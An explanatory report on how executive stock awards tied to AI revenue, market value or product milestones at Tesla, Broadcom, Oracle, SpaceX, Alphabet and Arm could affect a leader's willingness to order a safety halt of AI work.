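# Executive Stock Awards Tied to AI Growth, and Whether They Discourage a Safety Halt

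## How executive stock awards work

An executive stock award is pay in company shares, or in rights to buy them, that the executive keeps only if certain conditions are met. The condition may be a number of years in the job or a company-wide target. At companies that build or supply advanced AI, that target can be AI revenue, sales of an AI product, or a market value the company would reach only if investors expected its AI business to keep growing.

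The leader of such a company may one day have reason to order a halt, which is a decision to stop or delay training, releasing or selling an AI system for safety reasons even though doing so hurts the company. Holding a model back for a month without any loss does not count, nor does postponing a launch because the product is too slow. The harm may be lost sales, a lost lead over a rival or lower investor confidence, and a leader with a great deal of stock personally bears some of it. Whether pay that rewards growth makes the leader less willing to order a halt depends largely on how the awards pay out.

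### Salary, shares, options and milestones

Salary, which is fixed cash, is a small part of top executives' pay. In 2014, it made up 13% of the average pay of chief executives in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to *Executive Compensation*, a survey of the research by Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter (2017). Stock and options made up 60%, and bonuses and other items made up the rest.

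Restricted stock consists of shares that the executive can lose until stated conditions are met. In the simplest version, the only condition is time. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the award. If the share price falls from $100 to $60, restricted stock is still worth $60 a share, but an option to buy at $100 would bring in nothing if used that day. The same is true at $90 or $20, so an option holder has less reason than a holder of restricted stock to care how far the price drops. If the price rises to $150, using the option that day brings in $50.

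Companies shifted from options to restricted stock after 2000. Options grew from 19% of S&P 500 chief executives' pay in 1992 to 49% in 2000, then fell to 16% by 2014, while restricted stock rose from 7% to 44% between 2000 and 2014. Much of the newer stock depends on performance as well as time. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Rogue Wave Or Shifting Current* (2026), describes the standard award as three-year performance stock units, which are promises of shares whose number depends on results over that period, typically the return to shareholders. There has been some movement back towards awards that depend only on time. In November 2025 ISS, a proxy adviser (a firm that advises investors on how to vote their shares), stopped expecting companies to attach performance targets to most of their stock grants, and it now looks favourably on awards that vest over five years or longer.

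A milestone award is stock that an executive earns only when the company reaches stated targets, such as a market value or a number of robots delivered. It usually comes in tranches, which the executive earns separately. Tesla's 2025 award for Elon Musk is the best-known case. A&O Shearman treats such packages as outliers, but one-time awards of all kinds have become more common. In 2026, 29.4% of S&P 500 companies issued one, up from 15.8% in 2016.

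### One award from grant to sale

A hypothetical company has a billion shares worth $100 each. Its compensation committee, the group of directors that sets executive pay and decides whether targets were met, grants the chief executive one million shares of restricted stock in four tranches of 250,000. The tranches require annual AI revenue of $10 billion, $20 billion, $40 billion and $80 billion. The executive has ten years to reach these targets and must stay at the company for at least five.

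On the day of the grant, the executive has nothing to sell. In year three, revenue passes $10 billion, the committee confirms the figure, and the executive earns the first tranche. That tranche vests on the fifth anniversary of the grant, when the executive owns the shares outright. An executive who resigns before then loses it, even though the revenue target has been met. After vesting, the executive can sell, though companies commonly forbid insiders to trade in the weeks before publishing results. If the share price is then $180, selling the whole tranche brings in $45 million before tax. The other three tranches can still be earned until year ten, when any unearned ones lapse.

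Holders of options must also choose when to exercise them, which means buying the shares at the fixed price. Klein analysed 14,000 top executives in the United States and found that vesting restrictions and trading blackouts strongly affected when they exercised their options. The results also suggested that executives aim for a particular level of ownership and sell shares to move towards it.

How much an executive loses by halting work depends on when the halt happens. If the chief executive of the invented company delays a product by six months in year two, the company reaches its first revenue target later, but the executive may lose nothing from that tranche because the five-year condition would have held the shares back anyway. With the same delay in year ten, when revenue is just short of $80 billion, the executive would lose the entire fourth tranche.

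### Why the headline values mislead

We can now value the award on its second anniversary, when the share price has reached $160 and the company has not yet hit any target. On the grant date, the company judged the first two revenue targets probable and the last two improbable. We also assume that investors would pay $400 a share for a company with $80 billion of AI revenue.

| Figure | Calculation | Amount |
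|---|---|---|
| Accounting value at grant | 500,000 shares × $100 | $50 million |
| Maximum accounting value at grant | 1,000,000 shares × $100 | $100 million |
| Value at today's share price | 1,000,000 shares × $160 | $160 million |
| Value if the company meets every target | 1,000,000 shares × $400 | $400 million |

All four figures describe the same piece of paper. American companies put the first one in the main pay table of their annual filings, and they do so because of a choice that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, made in its *Proxy Disclosure Enhancements* (2009). Many who commented on the draft rule feared that reporting the maximum would overstate what boards meant to pay and put them off setting hard targets. The regulator agreed. It asked for the value at the probable outcome, with the maximum in a footnote. Even the footnote uses the share price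 on the day of the grant, so any later rise in the price, which is most of what a growth award offers, appears in neither number. (A target for market value works differently: accountants estimate the odds of reaching it and build them into the value, so a remote target makes the reported figure smaller.)

The larger figures, by contrast, overstate the award's value. The $160 million includes four unearned tranches, and the $400 million assumes a decade of success. An executive with most of their wealth in one company would also rationally value the award at less than its market price, because they cannot spread the risk. Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter cite calculations by Hall and Murphy that put this discount at 40 to 60% for typical ten-year options.

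Filings add to the confusion because the same award can appear at its grant value in one table, at its value on vesting in another, and in a third as compensation "actually paid", which has its own formula, according to JD Supra. Investors have told the SEC that they struggle to follow an award from grant to payout, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). On 13 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed new tables to fix this, including one that tracks each award through its life. Stock would count as "earned" only when it vests, a narrower meaning than in the example above. The old rules still apply. If the SEC adopted the new ones in 2027, companies with calendar financial years would first have to use them in their 2029 proxy statements.

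One part of the SEC's proposal would reduce the information available to anyone interested in halts. Since the 2009 rule, companies have had to discuss pay policies that create risks "reasonably likely to have a material adverse effect" on the company. The National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive Compensation Disclosure Rules* (2026) lists disclosure of compensation risk policies among the items that would be removed. The loss may be modest, because a company that finds no such risk doesn't have to report that it looked, and the test covers harm to the company rather than the broader harm its products might cause.

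### The case for paying in stock

Shareholders own a company but managers run it, and shareholders cannot watch everything managers do. A manager who owns no stock does not share the loss when wasteful spending lowers the company's value. Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, estimated that an American chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth, counting pay, options, shareholdings and the risk of dismissal. By that estimate, a chief executive who wasted $1 million of the company's value would lose $3,250.

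*CEO Incentives* (1990), written by the same two economists for a business audience, argued that how companies pay chief executives matters more than how much. It called for chief executives to own substantial stock, so that they would gain and lose with the other owners, and to face a more serious threat of dismissal. Many people hold the article partly responsible for the boom in stock options that followed. Murphy later attributed most of the boom to unintended consequences of decisions by Congress, in an article for ProMarket.

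Hall and Liebman argued in 1998 that a tiny percentage of a huge company is still a lot of money. In 2014, the median S&P 500 chief executive had an effective stake of only 0.34% in the company, but it was worth $67 million. Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter think the percentage stake and the dollar stake are each the right measure for different decisions. An unnecessary corporate jet costs the same at a large company as at a small one, so the executive's share of that cost depends on the percentage stake. A restructuring that raises the company's value by 1% is worth more at a larger company, so the executive's gain depends on the dollar stake. A safety halt seems much more like the restructuring, because its cost would grow with the size of the AI business. The dollar stake is therefore the better guide, and by that measure the heads of large companies have had strong incentives for decades.

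It is unclear whether those incentives improve decisions. According to a World Economic Forum article (2014), there is no evidence that chief executives with stronger incentives perform better, and Lehman Brothers, which collapsed in 2008, came closest of all the banks to the recommended pattern of high employee stock ownership. One bank is weak evidence about pay in general, but its collapse shows that people can hold a lot of stock and still ruin the company. Even if stock pay works as Jensen and Murphy hoped, it aligns the manager's interests with those of the owners. In their argument, the harm that people outside the company might suffer from an unsafe AI system matters only so far as it lowers the share price.

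### Delta and vega

Researchers usually describe an executive's incentives with two numbers. Delta is the dollar change in the executive's wealth when the share price changes by 1%:

delta = 1% × share price × (shares held + options held × option sensitivity)

Option sensitivity is the amount by which one option gains when the share gains a dollar. Suppose a chief executive holds two million shares and one million options, the share price is $100, and each option gains about 75 cents per dollar. Delta is then 1% × $100 × 2.75 million, or $2.75 million. For the median S&P 500 chief executive of 2014, with $67 million at stake, it was about $670,000. (Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter would rather researchers did not call this measure delta, since option traders use the word for the sensitivity itself. The usage has stuck all the same.)

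Vega is the dollar change in wealth when the share price's expected annual volatility rises, conventionally by one percentage point. Ordinary shares have almost no vega, but options gain value as volatility rises. If a share will end the year at either $90 or $110, with equal odds, an option to buy it at $100 pays $0 or $10, which averages $5. If the outcomes are $50 and $150 instead, the share is still worth $100 on average, but the option averages $25. Under the Black–Scholes model, the standard formula for pricing options, a five-year option to buy at $100 gains roughly 71 cents if expected volatility rises from 40% to 41% (with the share at $100 and interest rates at 4%). A million of these options would give an executive a vega of about $710,000. An executive with a high vega stands to gain from riskier bets, although studies disagree about how much this affects executives' decisions.

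Both numbers are approximations. *Are we using the wrong letters?* (2014) questions the use of Black–Scholes for executives' options. Unlike traders, executives generally cannot sell their options or fully hedge them. Options also pay out when the executive is already doing well, so a given delta from options probably motivates an executive less than the same delta from shares.

The two measures fit milestone awards worst, because a tranche is all or nothing. In year two, the invented company's share price is $160, and the first tranche is worth $40 million if the executive earns it. If a halt lowered the chance of ever reaching the first revenue target from 80% to 60%, the executive's expected loss on that tranche would be a fifth of $40 million, or $8 million, even if the share price did not move. An executive's wealth exposure is therefore the amount by which their personal wealth would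 change if either the share price or the chance of reaching milestones changed.

### Who could order a halt

The chief executive normally decides what the company trains and when it releases a product, and so could order a halt. The board of directors could also order one, or dismiss a chief executive who refused. A controlling shareholder, someone with enough votes to choose the directors, ordinarily cannot instruct the engineers but can replace the people who do. Some founders hold supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones and can let them keep control while owning a minority of the company.

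The 2009 rule also requires American companies to describe their board's leadership structure and its role in overseeing risk. It does not require an AI company to name the person who has the authority to stop a training run. Directors often receive stock too, so if they overrule the chief executive to halt training, they may lose money themselves, though usually much less than the chief executive would. The board also gets most of its information about safety problems from management. If one person is chief executive, chairs the board and controls the votes, nobody else in the company could maintain a halt against that person's wishes, so that person's financial exposure matters most.

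## Tesla's 2025 award for Elon Musk

Tesla makes electric cars and batteries and is developing self-driving software, driverless taxis and a humanoid robot, Optimus. On 3 September 2025 its board granted the chief executive, Elon Musk, 423,743,904 shares of restricted stock, or 12% of the company by the board's adjusted share count. Shareholders approved the award on 6 November. Musk keeps the shares only if Tesla reaches a series of targets by 3 September 2035, and some of those targets require it to deploy AI products on a huge scale. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), filed the day after the vote, includes the signed agreement and the summary of the award from the proxy statement of 17 September.

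The pay consultancy Meridian, in *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025), valued the award's shares at nearly $1 trillion if Tesla met every target. Tesla's preliminary accounting estimate, which allows for the chance of missing them, was $87.75 billion.

### The targets and how far Tesla has got

The award has twelve equal tranches of 35,311,992 shares. The first requires Tesla to have a market value of $2 trillion. The required value rises by $500 billion for each of the next nine tranches, to $6.5 trillion, and by $1 trillion for each of the last two, to $8.5 trillion. Tesla was worth about $1.4 trillion on 21 October 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (2026).

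Each tranche also requires operational milestones from a list of twelve. The first tranche requires any one of them, the second any two, and so on up to the last, which requires all twelve.

| Operational milestone | Latest figure | Names an AI product? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million vehicles delivered since Tesla began | Over 10 million (October 2026) | No |
| 10 million active self-driving subscriptions | 1.74 million (September 2026) | Yes |
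| 1 million robots delivered since the grant | Production has begun; outside deliveries expected in late 2027 | Yes |
| 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation | Over 300 Cybercabs in Austin, plus driverless cars in other cities (October 2026) | Yes |
| $50 billion of adjusted EBITDA in four consecutive quarters | $15.3 billion (year to June 2026) | No |
| $80 billion, $130 billion, $210 billion and $300 billion of adjusted EBITDA (four milestones) | As above | No |
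| $400 billion of adjusted EBITDA in each of three separate four-quarter periods (three milestones) | As above | No |

Tesla calculates adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit, by starting with net income, adding back interest, tax, depreciation and the cost of paying people in stock, and excluding gains and losses on digital assets such as bitcoin. The $15.3 billion is the sum of the four quarterly figures in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). The update also reports 9.7 million vehicles and 1.48 million subscriptions at the end of June, counted by the award's rules. Tesla delivered another 486,532 vehicles in the third quarter. The September subscription figure and the date for Optimus come from ClubAlfa's *Tesla consegna 486.532 auto nel terzo trimestre, ma l'utile crolla del 43%* (2026).

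On these figures, Tesla has not met any of the operational milestones, and Musk has not earned any of the shares.

### How Musk earns a tranche

Tesla calculates its market value each trading day by multiplying the closing share price by the number of shares outstanding. To meet a step, its average market value must reach the target over both the past six months and the past 30 days. Suppose Tesla were worth $2.1 trillion for five months, and then a halt cut its value to $1.6 trillion for the sixth. The six-month average would still be just above $2 trillion, but the 30-day average would be $1.6 trillion, so Tesla would miss the $2 trillion step. A milestone of either kind counts permanently once Tesla has met it, even if the share price or sales later collapse.

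The product milestones have their own counting rules:

- **Vehicles** count when a customer takes control of them, or when Tesla puts them into its own robotaxi service for the first time.
- **Subscriptions** must average 10 million a day over three consecutive months. One-off purchases count as well as monthly plans, but free trials do not.
- **Robots** count when control passes to a third party. Tesla plans to use the first Optimus robots itself, to collect training data, so those probably would not count.
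- **Robotaxis** must carry passengers without a human driver in the vehicle, and the fleet must average 1 million a day over three months. Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area has safety drivers, so it does not qualify.

A single car can count three times, as a vehicle, a subscription and a robotaxi.

When Tesla has reached both the market value and the number of operational milestones required for a tranche, directors without a personal interest in the award certify the result, and the shares become "earned". Musk can then vote them as he chooses, but he does not own them outright until they vest. A tranche earned by 3 September 2030 vests in March 2033, and one earned later vests in September 2035. Until a tranche vests, he must remain chief executive or, with the directors' approval, an executive in charge of product development or operations. He must also hold the shares for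 at least five years after earning them, apart from any he sells to pay tax.

To earn the last two tranches, Musk must also develop a plan for choosing the next chief executive, and the directors must approve it. He would automatically satisfy this condition by handing over the chief executive role and staying on as head of products or operations.

If Musk resigns, he loses everything that has not vested. If Tesla dismisses him without cause, his earned shares vest immediately and he loses the rest. "Cause" includes a continuous, wilful failure to follow the board's reasonable directives. So if the board ordered a halt and Musk kept refusing, he could in principle lose even the shares he had earned.

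(The proxy summary reads as if missing any one milestone by 2035 would cost Musk all his unvested shares. Under the signed agreement, which takes precedence, he would lose only the tranches whose milestones Tesla had missed.)

### One tranche in dollars

Tesla had 3,752,431,984 shares outstanding on 23 January 2026, according to its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026). If that number stayed the same, the share price would be about $533 at a market value of $2 trillion and $2,265 at $8.5 trillion.

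For each share that vests, Musk receives its value minus $334.09, the share price on the day of the grant. He can pay this offset in cash or give up shares of the same value.

| One tranche of 35,311,992 shares | At $2 trillion | At $8.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the share price | $18.8 billion | $80.0 billion |
| Offset | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Value to Musk before tax | $7.0 billion | $68.2 billion |

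All twelve tranches would be worth about $818 billion to Musk at the last step, or nearly $1 trillion before subtracting the offset.

Because of the offset, the award works more like a stock option than ordinary restricted stock. If the price were below $334.09 when a tranche vested, the offset would use up every share. At a market value of $1.4 trillion, the price is about $373, only 12% above that threshold. Musk's payout depends on the price on the vesting date, so a tranche he earned at $533 could still be worth nothing.

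Musk's unearned shares also appear to count towards Tesla's market value. In early 2026 Tesla used about 3.23 billion shares to calculate its basic earnings per share, roughly 520 million fewer than the number outstanding. That gap almost exactly matches the number of shares in this award plus the 96 million in a smaller interim award from August 2025. Without the shares in the larger award, Tesla would need a share price of about $601, rather than $533, to be worth $2 trillion.

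### Which targets depend on AI

Nine of the twelve operational milestones do not mention an AI product, so in principle Musk could earn nine tranches without Tesla selling any self-driving software or robots. The tenth tranche would require at least one of the three AI milestones, and the twelfth would require all three.

Only the vehicle target looks comfortably within reach without AI. Tesla delivered about 1.74 million vehicles in the year to September 2026, and at that pace it would reach 20 million in mid-2032, three years before the deadline. The lowest profit target is more than three times Tesla's recent adjusted EBITDA, though a much larger car and battery business might reach it. The $400 billion target is nearly four times Tesla's entire revenue in the year to June 2026, and Tesla seems unlikely to reach it without an enormous AI business.

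Even the first tranche requires a market value about 43% higher than in October 2026, so meeting the vehicle target alone would earn Musk nothing. Reuters attributes Tesla's current value to investors' hopes for self-driving software, robotaxis and humanoid robots, as well as energy storage. If Tesla dropped the AI products, its value would probably fall. The market-value steps therefore tie Musk's pay to AI more tightly than the product milestones do.

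A halt could briefly help Tesla meet the profit targets. Research spending reduces adjusted EBITDA, and Tesla spent $2.4 billion on research and development in the second quarter of 2026. A halt that cut this spending would raise adjusted EBITDA until lost sales outweighed the saving. Cutting spending on AI data centres would help much less, because most of their cost is recorded as depreciation, which adjusted EBITDA excludes.

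### What a one-year stop would do

The award's ten-year period keeps running if Tesla chooses to stop work. The agreement has an exception for some events outside the company's control, such as new regulation, but the examples here assume no exception applies.

Tesla added about 260,000 self-driving subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026. If it kept adding that many every quarter, its three-month average would pass 10 million in October 2034, more than ten months before the deadline. A year without growth would push that date to October 2035, and Tesla would miss the milestone by about seven weeks.

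Steady additions are a cautious assumption, because subscriptions grew by 67% in the year to September 2026. If that growth rate continued, Tesla would reach the milestone in spring 2030, and a one-year stop would delay it to spring 2031, after the 3 September 2030 cut-off for earlier vesting. If this were the first operational milestone Tesla met, and its market value were already high enough, the first tranche would vest in September 2035 instead of March 2033. Musk would have to stay another two and a half years to keep it. However, the earliest he could sell would move by only one year, from spring 2035 to spring 2036, because of the five-year holding rule.

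Tesla already has little time to meet the Optimus milestone. If outside deliveries begin at the end of 2027, it will have less than eight years to deliver a million robots, or about 130,000 a year on average. A one-year halt at the start would raise the required average to about 150,000. A halt near the end could set Tesla back further, since it would lose a year of output when its factories were presumably at their busiest. A halt after the millionth delivery would not affect the milestone.

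A much shorter stop could delay meeting the robotaxi target. If Tesla had 1.2 million robotaxis and took them all off the road for one month of a three-month period, the average for that period would be 800,000, and Tesla would have to wait for a three-month period with a higher average.

Ordinary delays use up the same time. In October 2026, Tesla postponed the launch of unsupervised driving in customers' cars to the second quarter of 2027, according to Tamindir's *Cybercab, Hisse Değeri Düşen Tesla'nın Kurtuluşu Olabilir* (2026).

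Missing a product milestone may cost Musk less than it seems, because Tesla can meet the milestones in any order. If Tesla abandoned Optimus for good but met every other target, Musk would lose only the twelfth tranche, worth $68.2 billion at the last market-value step. If Tesla reached a market value of $3 trillion, he would earn three tranches whether it had met five operational milestones or only four. In that case, a halt would cost him shares only if it kept the market value from reaching a step or left Tesla with fewer milestones met than market-value steps reached.

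Tesla and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, have formed committees of directors to consider a merger, which could change these calculations. Depending on its structure, the deal could count as a change in control of Tesla. In that case, the operational milestones would no longer apply, and the award would depend only on Tesla's market value, based on the deal price or the latest closing price, whichever was higher. At $2 trillion, Musk would earn the first tranche even if Tesla had met no product targets, and it would vest immediately. He would forfeit the whole award if the value were $1.4 trillion. If Tesla bought SpaceX instead, each remaining market-value target would rise by the purchase price.

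### The board's reasons

The directors said the award was mainly meant to keep Musk. In a letter to shareholders, Tesla said the board had considered a future without him and decided not to risk it while companies were "competing to be the first to bring groundbreaking AI technologies to market". According to Meridian, Musk had publicly demanded at least 25% of the votes if he was to stay, as well as assurance that Tesla would pay him for his past work. The long vesting periods fit the aim of keeping him, since he could earn a tranche in 2029 and still lose it by leaving in 2032.

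The directors also argued that Musk would receive nothing unless he delivered extraordinary results for shareholders. That is a fair description of the later tranches, but less so of the first. Tesla could meet the vehicle milestone by selling cars at its present rate, and its market value would have to grow by only about 4% a year from October 2026 to reach $2 trillion before the deadline. Musk would then receive about $7 billion before tax, a small part of the award but a large payment for modest growth.

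The board's case for speed is hard to reconcile with a safety halt. If the award is meant to help Tesla get ahead in AI, a leader who slows down for safety reasons is working against that purpose. None of the twelve milestones includes a safety condition, such as a maximum crash rate for robotaxis.

### Are the targets too loose?

Critics object that Tesla has defined some of the products so broadly that Musk could meet the targets without delivering what the board advertised. The wording of the definitions provides considerable support for this objection.

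The self-driving milestone covers any advanced driving system that provides "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions". Tesla already counts subscriptions to FSD (Supervised), which requires the driver's constant attention and, by the company's own description, does not make a car autonomous. The agreement sets no minimum price, so Tesla could cut the price sharply to gain subscribers.

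A "bot" is any robot or other mobile physical product that uses AI, other than a vehicle. It need not be humanoid, expensive or particularly useful, so a cheap household robot might qualify. The agreement does not define "third party", so it is unclear whether robots sold to Musk's other companies would count. The directors who administer the award have the final say on such questions if they act in good faith.

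The best defense of the loose definitions is that the market-value steps limit what Musk could gain from them. A million toy robots would meet the milestone, but they would probably not persuade investors that Tesla was worth trillions of dollars more. It would also have been difficult in 2025 to describe precisely a robot that Tesla might sell in 2034. These arguments seem reasonable for the award as a whole, but they are weaker for a tranche where Tesla has already reached the market value and needs only one more milestone.

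Loose definitions could even reduce the effect of a limited halt on Musk's award. If Tesla stopped its driverless service because of a safety problem, it could keep selling the supervised version and still progress towards 10 million subscriptions. If the target counted only fully autonomous cars, the same halt would stop that progress.

### The August 2025 interim award

A month before the main award, the board granted Musk the 96 million interim shares at a purchase price of $23.34 each. They were to vest after two years if he remained in a senior role, with no product, profit or market-value targets. A halt could therefore reduce their value without preventing him from earning them.

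The interim award was a substitute for options that Tesla granted Musk in 2018 and a Delaware judge later struck down. Musk was not supposed to benefit from both, so the interim shares would be forfeited or reduced if he got the options back. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the 2018 award in December 2025.

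## Other awards tied to AI revenue, computing capacity or market value

Tesla's award combines product counts, profit and market value. Other companies that build or supply AI have tied executives' stock to AI revenue, computing capacity, the value of a single AI business, or the share price alone. A halt that stops sales reduces AI revenue almost immediately. It reduces market value only if investors expect it to hurt the business, and it may not slow data centre construction at all.

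Broadcom, Arm and Oracle mostly supply the companies that train and run AI models. Their executives could refuse to sell, but a customer's decision to halt is more likely to affect their pay.

### AI revenue at Broadcom and Oracle

Broadcom designs custom AI chips and the networking equipment that connects them. On 3 September 2025 its independent directors granted the chief executive, Hock Tan, performance stock units. According to Broadcom's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), the number of units depends entirely on the company's highest AI revenue in any four consecutive quarters between the start of fiscal 2028 and the end of fiscal 2030 (November 2027 to about the start of November 2030).

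| AI revenue in the best four quarters | Payout | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion or less | 0% | 0 |
| $90 billion | 100% | 610,521 |
| $105 billion | 200% | 1,221,042 |
| $120 billion or more | 300% | 1,831,563 |

Between these levels the payout rises in a straight line. From $90 billion to $120 billion, each extra $1 billion of AI revenue earns Tan about 40,700 shares, twice as many as it does between $60 billion and $90 billion. Chang and Chen's *Broadcom offers US$600M incentive to CEO for AI business growth* values the award at about $205 million at target and over $616 million at the maximum, based on September 2025 share prices. At those prices, each extra $1 billion of revenue in the upper range would earn him shares worth nearly $14 million. Tan must stay until the end of fiscal 2030 to receive any shares, with exceptions for events such as death or dismissal without cause.

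On paper, this award links pay to AI sales more directly than any other covered here, but Broadcom now forecasts sales well above the targets. Its AI revenue was $20.2 billion in fiscal 2025, so the directors could fairly call $120 billion ambitious. A year after the grant, the company was forecasting about $115 billion for 2027 and $230 billion for 2028, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. AI sales in 2028 could fall almost half short of that forecast and Tan would still earn every share.

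The best-four-quarters rule protects him further, because a year-long halt at any point in the 12-quarter measuring period would leave at least four consecutive quarters untouched. A strong fiscal 2028 would also fix the number of shares, so a later halt could reduce only their value. A halt could reduce the number of shares only if it came early and did lasting damage, for example by leading customers to abandon planned data centres.

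One of those customers is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings* reports that Anthropic placed orders worth $10 billion and $11 billion in 2025. Broadcom may fill those orders before the measuring period begins, but their size shows how much one developer's decision could change the revenue figure for Tan's award. The effect of a halt would depend on what the developer stopped. Broadcom counts revenue from products "used or expected to be used by our customers for AI enablement", whether the chips train new models or run existing ones. A developer that stopped training but kept serving its current models might still buy chips.

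Shareholders asked why the directors had chosen AI revenue over the share price. The directors replied that AI revenue was the most accurate and direct measure of progress during the industry's shift to AI. Tan is still exposed to the share price. In return for the new award, he agreed to keep the after-tax shares from an earlier award, due to vest in October 2027, until the end of fiscal 2030, or 2032 if he resigns without good reason.

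Oracle, which sells software and rents out data-centre capacity, uses revenue for a much smaller part of its awards. In September 2025 it replaced its chief executive, Safra Catz, with Clay Magouyrk and Mike Sicilia. Gerut (2025) reported in *Oracle’s new Gen X and Millennial CEOs get stock options* that the two received options worth $350 million in total. Fintool, a financial-data site, puts Magouyrk's grant at $250 million, which leaves $100 million for Sicilia.

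Four-fifths of Magouyrk's options vest over four years if he stays. The remaining fifth, worth $50 million at grant, also depends on unspecified revenue metrics over the three years to 31 May 2028. The exercise price is the market price on 24 September 2025.

These metrics can depend on AI without mentioning it. At the end of February 2026, Oracle had $553 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet recorded, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and it attributed most of that quarter's increase to large AI contracts. If big customers stopped using the capacity for a year, the interruption would cover a third of the performance period, and Magouyrk could lose the $50 million portion. The other $200 million would still vest, although a lower share price could leave those options worthless.

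### Computing capacity at SpaceX

In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok models. SpaceX replaced Musk's xAI award with about 302 million shares of restricted stock. He earns all of them only if SpaceX operates data centres in space that deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year and reaches a market value of about $6.56 trillion. *Elon Musk’s Moonshot SpaceX Pay Hinges on Mars City Development* (2026) puts the maximum payout at about $154 billion. Rallies' *SpaceX Grants Musk 1.3B Super-Voting Shares in $175B Compensation for $75B IPO* reports that the award has 12 market-value steps.

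These share counts come from SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus. According to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026), the company split its shares five for one on 4 May, so earlier counts must be multiplied by five for comparison.

The computing target of "100 terawatts a year" is ambiguous because a terawatt is already a rate of energy use. It could mean adding that much capacity every year or running that much for a year. Either way, the target is far off. SpaceX reported about one gigawatt of computing capacity in March 2026, all on the ground, and 100 terawatts is 100,000 times as much. Its capacity had roughly tripled in a year. If SpaceX kept up that pace and could put all the new capacity in orbit, it would reach 100 terawatts in about ten years. If capacity doubled each year instead, it would take nearly 17. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s proposed pay package in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, notes that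 the company plans to start deploying AI computing in orbit as early as 2028.

A halt to AI training would not necessarily slow this down, because SpaceX could pause work on Grok and keep building data centres. It could also rent out the idle capacity, as it already rents computers to Anthropic. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after an initial period at a lower rate. Either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so a halt at Anthropic could cost SpaceX up to $15 billion a year in revenue.

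The market-value condition is more sensitive to a halt. SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) gave an expected offer price of $135 a share, which implies a value of roughly $1.7 trillion on the share count used for the payout estimates. The top step requires almost four times that. Investors might doubt that SpaceX could reach that value if it stopped developing its own models, even if other companies' work filled its data centres.

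Musk's other SpaceX award is larger but much less sensitive to a halt. The board granted him 1 billion shares in January 2026, in 15 equal tranches, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). Each tranche requires SpaceX to reach a market-value target, the highest being $7.5 trillion, and to establish a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. The award has no deadline, but Musk must still work for SpaceX when the board certifies the result. A year without AI sales would hardly affect his chance of earning the award, unless SpaceX was counting on those sales to pay for the colony.

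Musk's two SpaceX awards would together be worth $760 billion at their top market values, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Could Earn $760 Billion From His SpaceX Pay Packages* (2026). He can earn neither for many years, if ever. His existing stake of roughly 5 billion shares was worth about $825 billion in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). A halt that worried investors would reduce the value of that stake the same day.

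### Waymo in Alphabet's award

Alphabet owns Google, which develops the Gemini AI models, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. On 4 March 2026 its compensation committee approved a three-year award for the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Alphabet's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) divides it as follows:

| Part of the award | Target value | Range | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet performance units | $126 million | 0–200% | Return to shareholders compared with S&P 100 companies, over two and three years |
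| Alphabet restricted units | $84 million | Fixed number | Staying until January 2029 |
| Waymo units | About $130 million | 0–200% | Increase in Waymo's value per unit over three years |
| Wing units | About $45 million | 0–200% | Increase in the value per unit of Wing, a drone-delivery company, over three years |

Waymo units make up about a third of the target value of Pichai's award. If he took Waymo's cars off the road after a serious safety problem, he would put that third at risk, because he would receive no Waymo units if their value failed to rise over the period. Delaying a Gemini model would probably not affect those units. An award tied to one business can therefore discourage a halt there more than a halt elsewhere.

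Pichai's Waymo award depends on the company's value after three years, so a stop early in the period might cost him nothing if the business recovered, while one shortly before the end could cost him a lot. Waymo has no public share price, and Alphabet calculates its value with its usual valuation method. The effect of a stop would therefore also depend on how that method accounted for the stop.

A delay to Gemini would affect Pichai through his Alphabet shares. His performance units compare Alphabet with the other S&P 100 companies. If every AI developer halted together, several of those companies would fall too, so Pichai would lose less than if Alphabet halted alone. This would protect him only partly, because the index also includes banks, drug makers and retailers that a halt might barely affect.

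The committee said it wanted Pichai to focus on developing and expanding businesses such as Waymo and Wing, and that the board would keep active oversight of important matters at both. The formula rewards a safety record only to the extent that accidents reduce the value of the units.

At grant-date values, the stock could be worth up to $686 million. Pichai could end up with more than that, because the shares and units might be worth much more by the time he receives them. Fortune (2026) reported $692 million, which matches the $686 million plus three years of salary at $2 million a year. It also described the package as a 34,500% increase in compensation, which compares the three-year maximum with a single year's salary. But the target values of the two Alphabet stock grants were the same as in 2022.

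### Share prices at Arm and Meta

Arm designs processors that other companies build into phones and, increasingly, AI data centres. For its annual meeting on 9 September 2026, it proposed a one-time award of 425,000 performance units for its chief executive, Rene Haas. According to TechSpot, he would earn a quarter of them if Arm's market value reached $1 trillion by 31 March 2029, and all of them only at $2 trillion. Reports put the award at about $800 million, or about $1,880 a unit, which is roughly the price of an Arm share if the company were worth $2 trillion.

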